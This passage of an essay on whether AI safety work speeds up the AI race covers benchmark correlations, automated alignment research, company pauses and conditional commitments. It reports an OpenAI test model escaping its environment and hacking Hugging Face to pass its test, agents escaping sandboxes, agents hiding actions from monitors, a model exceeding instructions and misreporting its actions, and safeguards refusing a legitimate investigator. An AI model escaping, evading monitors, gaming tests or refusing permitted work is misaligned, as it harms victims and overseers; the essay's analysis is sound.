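| Reading questions used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ | −37% |
| Resisting tricks that people have written to get harmful answers | HarmBench | −31% |
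| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. Their results also suggest that recognising ethical behaviour is different from behaving ethically, since more capable models were better at the first but more inclined to flatter users.

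These correlations describe benchmarks and don't show that safety research speeds up AI development. Even if truthfulness rises with capability across 26 models, a researcher might still make one of them more truthful without improving anything else. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of it, the Brier score, follows accuracy almost perfectly across models, but it can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on the same model. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

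Later studies support the general concern but not every detail. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them meant to measure safety. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was negative, so more capable models did worse. The bias result partly conflicts with that of Ren and colleagues, who found most bias benchmarks fairly independent of capability. Refusals showed a different pattern: models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones.

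Desai and colleagues also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade free answers tended to correlate with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. Some of the correlation between safety and capability benchmarks may therefore exist because they share a format, such as multiple choice.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tested whether models acting as agents choose dangerous means, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a widely used ranking of chatbots. This fits the distinction in the 2024 study, because the test is closer to measuring behaviour than knowledge. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues showed that the correlation can depend heavily on the scoring rule. In one benchmark, models read records of an agent's actions and decide whether they were safe. The official score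 had a 76% correlation with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 16%, down from 85% with the first nine models. A sample of 26 models may also be too small to settle such questions, especially when several come from the same developer.

### When a test becomes a target

Some safety organisations publish tests of how capable AI is, so that governments and the public can see danger coming. One widely cited measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Developers can also use this measure to see how their models compare with their rivals' at long tasks done independently, including the software engineering that goes into building AI.

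A contributor to METR's set of tasks writes in *Measuring is not enough anymore* that laboratories probably aim for a higher position on METR's graph, and that this drives a noticeable part of short-term progress. The contributor is now "less proud" of having worked on such tests. This is an insider's impression, and developers might have worked on long tasks even without the graph, since customers pay for agents that can finish them.

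A participant in the forum discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* makes the opposing argument that developers already have private tests, so they learn little from a public one, while everyone else learns a great deal. A test may also cover too small a part of a skill to be useful for training. The argument about private tests is stronger for large companies than for small ones, which may not have good tests of their own. It also leaves out publicity, which may lead a company to work harder on whatever a famous graph ranks, even if it already knows from its own tests how good its model is.

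Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models or contain dangerous information. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore suggests that developers share some tests only with governments, other laboratories and outside evaluators. Developers can still compete for the published score even if the questions are secret.

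Tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are less likely than tests of useful work to become targets for AI companies, since few companies would advertise a high score on them. The difficult cases are abilities that are both dangerous and valuable, such as writing software or doing AI research.

### Automating safety research

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic researchers and fellows built from Claude Opus 4.8. The system worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document, mostly in small models from other developers.

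For each problem, several AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the result with the others. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For instance, a method that raised how often a model behaved well from 60% to 70% achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The system combined the scores from several benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one reduced the total to zero. It also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

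For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Separately, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

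In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

Most of the skills involved are not specific to safety. An agent that can read papers, propose a training method, write the code and learn from the result can do the same to raise scores on a mathematics or programming benchmark. In this system, safety scores were the goal and general ability was a minimum requirement, but a developer could swap the two. Chen and colleagues put their code online, which probably adds little to the race on its own because developers already have strong reasons to automate AI research. It could also speed up releases through risk compensation, if easier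 fixes make developers more confident.

Chen and colleagues warn that automation may also improve alignment more slowly than capability, because harder alignment failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, whereas feedback on capability is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) warns that much alignment research has no clear measure of success, so AI systems could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then believe that a dangerous model was safe.

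Suppose, hypothetically, that AI makes easily scored work ten times faster and other work twice as fast. If 90% of capability research is easy to score, capability research becomes about seven times faster overall. If only half of safety research is easy to score, safety research becomes about three times faster. Safety researchers would get much more done each month but still fall behind capability researchers.

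### Judging a line of work in advance

Intuition is a poor way to tell which projects will improve safety more than they speed up AI development. Ren and colleagues collected plausible arguments for and against many kinds of safety research, and found that these arguments did not reliably predict which benchmarks correlated with capability. They recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability.

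Researchers can test a technique more directly in a small trial by applying it to one model and measuring how much safer and how much more useful the model becomes. The check Chen and colleagues used flags only methods that make a model worse at other tasks, but a researcher worried about supply would also look for methods that make it better. People preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a far larger one trained without it, which was an early sign of the method's commercial value.

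Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that remain or get worse as models grow, which by their measurements include flattery and weak resistance to misuse. But some persistent problems also make AI harder to sell. Businesses hesitate to give an agent access to their email if a hidden instruction could make it leak their secrets, so fixing that problem would make users safer and also let developers deploy agents more widely. Work that only reveals a problem, such as a test for deception, usually gives a developer less to sell than work that fixes it.

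If a company would soon do the work itself, safety researchers who do it first gain only a head start, and they need a plan for using it. They can compare the value of that head start with the research time lost elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people will be doing useful safety research in the last months before AI becomes dangerous. If the danger arrives a week sooner, they lose 1,000 weeks of work, or about 19 researcher-years. If work on human feedback brought the danger forward by half a week, in line with Christiano's guess, it had to save the field about 10 researcher-years to be worthwhile. If it brought the danger forward by the four to eight weeks that Habryka's figures imply, it had to save between 77 and 154. Neither estimate includes the harm from any new competitors that the work attracts.

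## Does holding back strengthen less careful rivals?

A developer that does not want to speed up the race can hold back by releasing a model later, pausing training, or making its models refuse requests that might cause harm. But customers who can't get what they want from that developer may go to a competitor, and their payments help the competitor buy more chips. Researchers may move to the developers with the strongest models, and governments tend to consult those developers. Displacement occurs when restraint shifts these advantages to a less careful rival.

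How much a developer loses depends partly on what it holds back. A company that delays a release loses sales but can keep improving the model in private. If it stops training, its technology also falls behind.

### How much does a competitor gain?

Suppose a careful developer is two months ahead of its nearest competitor. If it stops work for one month, it is still a month ahead. If it stops for five months, it falls three months behind. But if the competitor also stops for four of those months, the developer keeps a one-month lead. How much holding back helps rivals therefore depends on how close they are, how long the developer holds back and whether others do the same.

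Losing ground is not yet a backfire, because the developer may have used the time to make its AI safer. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning the race, and its AI would then carry a 10% risk of disaster, while its competitors' AI would carry a 20% risk. The total risk is 16%. Extra testing would cut the developer's own risk to 8%, but the delay would pass some of its chance of winning to the competitors. If it loses 5 points of that chance, the total risk falls to 15.8%. If it loses 10 points, the total rises to 16.4%. In general, holding back lowers the risk if

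p(s − s′) > q(r − s′)

Here p is the developer's original chance of winning, and q is the part of that chance that passes to competitors. The developer's risk falls from s to s′, and the competitors' risk is r. With the figures above, the break-even value of q is about 6.7 percentage points. If the competitors also test more and their risk falls to 19%, the break-even value rises to nearly 13 points.

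Displacement does the most damage when the competitors are much less careful. If their risk had also been 10%, the developer could have lost its entire chance of winning without raising the total risk above its earlier level. Sometimes restraint neither slows a rival nor strengthens it much, as probably happened when the United States gave up biological weapons and the Soviet Union secretly built more.

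### The Claude that stayed private

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had worried a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He also called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

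OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that 100 million people used it in January, and Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI that month. By early March 2023, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic had been willing to hold Claude back when releasing it would have shown the public something new, but it had less reason to wait after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

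Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot could have delayed the public chatbot race by at most eight months, and probably less, because a newly trained model needs more work before a company can sell it. The decision may also have failed to reassure OpenAI, the competitor that mattered most, since OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out after hearing of Anthropic's chatbot. OpenAI's leaders apparently could not count on Anthropic to keep the chatbot private.

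A single release by OpenAI led both Anthropic and Google to stop holding back. Amodei has compared Anthropic's decision to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), an article about the company, he argues that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly, and says he wants to change those conditions.

OpenAI gained customers, money and fame that might have gone to Anthropic, so this is a fairly clear case of displacement. It is less clear that the decision backfired. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, that might have led Google to declare its "code red" a few months earlier. Anthropic also recovered well enough to have one of the strongest models in the world four years later. On balance, the decision probably gained a little time and set the company back considerably, though nobody can show that people used that time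 for anything they could not have done later.

### A promise with an exit

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It replaced that policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On that reading, Anthropic would pause only when doing so would do little to help rivals take its place.

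The new policy has one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more ambitious list that it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts will review these reports in some circumstances.

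Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because tests were too crude to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too weak.

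Governments had also moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. A company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the most dangerous models on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report on preventing model theft, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

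This last reason is the strongest argument from displacement. A company that promises to wait until it has such security, but can't get it without a government's help, may end up waiting forever. Its competitors would then have enough time to overtake it, however far behind they started.

Critics replied that Anthropic had given in to the race it was supposed to resist. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation that Zvi Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Every developer can use the same excuse, because each can point to competitors that have not promised to stop.

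Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a different objection. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products could already do. She thinks the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. If she is right, Anthropic gave up less in version 3.0 than its defenders and other critics suppose.

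An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that the company had always been free to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, and that the company was responsible for this impression. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold it to account.

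Anthropic and its critics agree about much of why the company changed its promise. Two of its reasons concern what others had failed to do, which is close to what the critics mean by the race dynamic. They disagree about whether a company that expects this pressure should give way to it. Anthropic had been able to introduce the third level of safeguards at what it called reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels that one company might be unable to meet.

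The way Anthropic made the promise may have done more harm than the exit itself, because restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust. If a developer states its conditions plainly and later invokes them, its rivals learn only that the conditions were not met. But if it let people believe the promise was unconditional, rivals have a reason to discount future promises, including those from other companies.

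### When a safeguard turns a defender away

Developers also hold back when they make the models they sell refuse dangerous requests. In July 2026, such refusals led Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, to turn to a Chinese model. The company had discovered that a system of AI agents had broken into its servers, and its staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker.

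Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models that other companies sell over the internet. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

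The attacker had no such difficulty. Willison (2026), a software developer, explains that it was an unreleased OpenAI model whose hacking skills the company had been testing with its safeguards turned off. The model escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help it pass the test. Willison considers the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to defend.

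Hugging Face did not name the models that refused or call them American. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) says an unnamed model from a leading American company refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can block a legitimate user, but weak evidence that they shift much business to China. Hugging Face ran the Chinese model itself, so Z.ai gained publicity and probably little or no money. Running the model in-house also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company, which would have been a reason to use a downloadable model even if the commercial ones had worked. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other companies to have a capable model they can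 run themselves ready before an attack.

Developers can reduce this kind of displacement by checking who their users are. In November, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic claims that in early tests Fable 5.2 unnecessarily blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor (Business Today, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The same month, OpenAI tightened its safeguards against hacking and warned that they might hinder some security testing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

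### The pauses of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face also led OpenAI to stop some of its own work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Besides the break-in, it cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

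OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays". The monitoring of its models continued after the pause, and OpenAI estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as running them. A competitor that skipped such monitoring could therefore do roughly a fifth more of the same work with the same chips.

The September pause followed another failure, on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI had made since July had not been enough. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found ways out of their restricted environments and onto the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier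 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

Other developers kept working during these months, though some of them also held back.

| Date in 2026 | Who held back | What competitors did |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it disclosed on 31 August |
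| Early September | Nobody announced a new pause | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Mid-September | Meta said it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns | OpenAI was training again, until 20 September |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access |
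| Late September to 17 November | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at a lower price than Fable 5.1 |

OpenAI ended the last of these episodes by releasing a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had been dissatisfied with how well GPT-6.1 Astra kept to its instructions and reported its actions to users.

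OpenAI had lost ground by the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an index that combines many tests. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had been selling since September, scored about 57. OpenAI also cut its prices by 20%, to the level of Fable 5.2's.

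Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably explains little of this. If the model's capability was between its predecessor's and its successor's, it would have scored between 57 and 62, and Fable 5.2 would still have overtaken it on 9 November. At most, OpenAI gave up a few weeks in first place. The training pauses could have set OpenAI back further if they delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not published the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

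There is also no evidence that Google sped up because OpenAI had paused. News of the September pause came out only a few days before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, and such a model takes months to build. Google would almost certainly have been ready to announce it at about the same time whatever OpenAI did.

These pauses were also too short to show what a long one would do. OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones. If its business customers signed one-year contracts spread evenly over the year, only about 3% would have come up for renewal during the 11 days in September. OpenAI could also still attract investors. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its stock market listing until the following year and Anthropic's was days away.

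Several of the pauses also followed safety incidents, so they are a poor test of whether a company will give up an advantage out of caution. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI would have needed to repair its defences even if it had cared only about lawsuits and its reputation. Anthropic had reported incidents too. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example because it followed from tests rather than an incident, but there was also a commercial reason for it, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

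If some customers did leave, they may not have gone to a less careful company. Anthropic, an obvious alternative, had stopped some of its own work that summer. The pauses by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta partly overlapped, which would have reduced any shift to rivals, but mostly because the companies ran into similar problems at about the same time. The heads of several companies called for a slower pace in September, but none of these pauses depended on a competitor pausing too.

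A competitor that wanted to match OpenAI's restraint would also have had trouble tracking what OpenAI was doing. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that relied on public information could have kept holding back for three weeks after OpenAI had restarted. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that a review earlier in the year had found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

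## Which safeguards keep a safety effort from making the race worse?

If two companies could each see when the other's pause started and ended, each could promise to pause for as long as the other did, so neither would have to pause alone.

### Promises that depend on each other

Alder and Birch, the two developers in the earlier example, each get 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. A developer that restrains alone gets 0. If one that races alone gets 3, an unconditional promise to restrain is worth making only if the other developer is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

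Suppose Alder instead promises to restrain itself only while Birch verifiably does the same. If Birch races, Alder races too and gets 2, as it would have without the promise. If Birch has made a matching promise, both restrain themselves and get 4. Alder loses nothing by offering the promise, no matter how little it trusts Birch.

The same promise works if racing alone pays 5. If a developer breaks the promise to get the 5, its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out, and both end up with 2. So each chooses between 4 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual racing. Alder would lose something by promising only if Birch were willing to restrain while Alder raced, and with these payoffs Birch has no reason to.

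This assumes that each developer notices a breach immediately. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year, racing alone has a payoff of 5, and a breach stays hidden for part of the year.

| How long a breach stays hidden | Payoff for the developer that cheats | Payoff for the developer that keeps its promise | How likely the other must be to keep its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | 2 | 2 | Any chance is enough |
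| 3 months | 2.75 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 6 months | 3.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 9 months | 4.25 | 0.5 | 43% |

Mutual restraint gives a payoff of 4, so cheating is attractive only if a breach can stay hidden for more than eight months. The last column shows how much trust a developer needs for joining to be better than racing from the start. Even slow inspections reduce the trust required. But payoffs in a real race may not build up evenly. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a secret three-month sprint could decide the race, and inspectors would have to notice it within weeks.

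A promise between Alder and Birch doesn't restrain a third developer, Cedar. If Cedar is close enough to overtake them, they need to include it, but every extra member makes an agreement harder to reach. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 73% for three developers and 35% for ten. So it makes sense to include only the developers that could catch up while the others hold back.

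Restraint must also be reversible. A company that pauses a training run can restart it if a rival cheats, because it still has its chips and staff, whereas one that has sold its chips cannot. The rival must also believe the threat to restart. In one case in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader does best to pause even while a weaker rival races. The rival can see that the leader would only hurt itself by resuming, so the threat gives it no reason to stop.

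### What companies and governments have tried

Companies, their employees and governments have made several promises and proposals that contain parts of a conditional commitment.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter clause | A careful rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI | Damage to its reputation | OpenAI has not publicly invoked it |
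| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing, since it requests tools for later use | Nobody | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Evaluators start at once, while limits on progress await agreement | Outside evaluators | Critical public reports | METR has staff inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised similar access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signing it | Outside auditors or evaluators | Damage to a company's reputation | Six companies signed |
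| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | An AI incident, for the warning channel | No announced inspectors | Diplomatic friction | The two leaders promised more cooperation in November |

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Such a promise could lead two rivals to work together near the end of the race, when haste is most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers for a similar reason.

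But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. It need not act if it believes it is ahead, and if it is behind, it has a motive to find fault with the leader. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, but they meant their own systems.

OpenAI has also since described the clause more loosely. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it summarised the clause as helping other organisations advance safety instead of racing with them late in AGI development. Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. The charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so it is unclear how much of the original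 promise remains.

The employees' letter of 28 July 2026 had a more modest aim. In it, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that the total soon reached 1,224. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

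The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Still, in a stag hunt it helps to know that people in rival companies would like to hold back if others did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. But in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". This is an argument for a conditional commitment if he would accept a pause that China verifiably joined, but an argument against any agreement if he thinks China would cheat no matter what inspectors saw.

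*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The plan has three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

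Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting inspectors in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This step does little harm if nobody follows, because a company with inspectors can keep developing. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

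Competition law is also an obstacle to the second step, because it restricts agreements between rivals, and an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from joint safety testing and other cooperation that clearly helps. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

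Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan proposed by the leading company, Anthropic. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit Anthropic, which was also preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't make the plan wrong, but it gives rivals a reason to distrust it. They might more readily accept limits set by someone with no stake in the result.

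More companies signed the White House accord, but it commits them to less, and a company could meet all its terms without slowing down. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, it has no legal force.

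The United States and China had announced their own arrangement four days earlier. Reuters described a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The channel could help if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, since the victim might otherwise suspect a deliberate attack. But neither government can learn from the channel whether the other is holding back.

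### What can an evaluator tell a rival?

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the testing organisation, is the most developed attempt at verification so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

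An assessment that METR began earlier, under looser terms, shows how hard it is to satisfy the public without helping competitors. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The range of uncertainty was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

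Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and acknowledged that the evidence was also commercially sensitive. His concern about competitors is reasonable, but a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR, which saw the evidence and could disclose that its conclusions depended on it.

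A conditional commitment could work with much less information. If two companies agreed not to train a model above a certain size, each would need to know only whether the other was keeping to the limit. The same evaluators could work in both companies and tell each "yes" or "no" without revealing how its rival trains models. Publishing more could also be dangerous, because in Emery and colleagues' model of a race, competitors cut more corners if they learn they are nearly level.

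Verification is harder between states. Rendall and colleagues ask whether governments would accept as much monitoring as an agreement might need. They also expect superintelligence to eventually become possible on widely available hardware, so chip inspections may work for only a limited time. Governments would have to find another method before then.

### Building and publishing less

A safety-minded company can limit its effect on the race by training only models weaker than those already on sale, which gives its rivals less reason to hurry. The company then has almost no chance of winning, so its entry reduces the danger only if its good example lowers the risk from its rivals by more than the extra competition raises it.

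OpenAI rejected the safeguard of staying behind the frontier, writing in its charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society. A company that stays behind earns less, struggles to attract researchers and may not see new dangers first. It must also keep advancing as the frontier moves, and its investors will probably press it to close the gap.

Amodei's own account of how Anthropic influences its rivals weakens the case for being first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz's response to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei concedes that a company in second place can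 also influence rivals this way. Outside evaluators weaken the case further, since METR's staff can study a leading company's systems without building a competing model, though only for as long as the company gives them access.

Researchers can reduce the supply of ideas that rivals can use by limiting what they publish. In its charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less of its research over time but to share more work on safety, policy and standards. This division is hard to apply to research that helps with both safety and capability, such as scaling laws. One compromise is to give evaluators the full method immediately and the public only the result, then publish the rest after a fixed delay. If rivals would need eight months to discover the method themselves, publishing it after six saves them at most two months. During the delay, outsiders can't repeat the work, and small safety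 groups without special access fall behind. A company may also call ordinary trade secrets dangerous to justify withholding them.

Safety researchers can also favour defensive technology, which protects people without making AI more capable. Altman gives the example of countermeasures that work against any pathogen, in case an AI model helps someone create a new one. Better ventilation in public buildings would be one such measure. Altman also wants developers to use AI to secure widely used software. This is less purely defensive because attackers can use the same models, so the software's maintainers need access first. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether developers can shift the balance towards defenders in the case of superintelligence. Protection against germs and hackers would also do little against an AI that found some other way to escape human control.

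### Moves and words that a rival will notice

A protective move is less likely to provoke a rival that can see it is defensive, which is the first of Jervis's two conditions. Guarding a laboratory against theft meets this condition fairly well, but cutting off another country's supply of chips does not, because it holds that country back whatever its intentions are.

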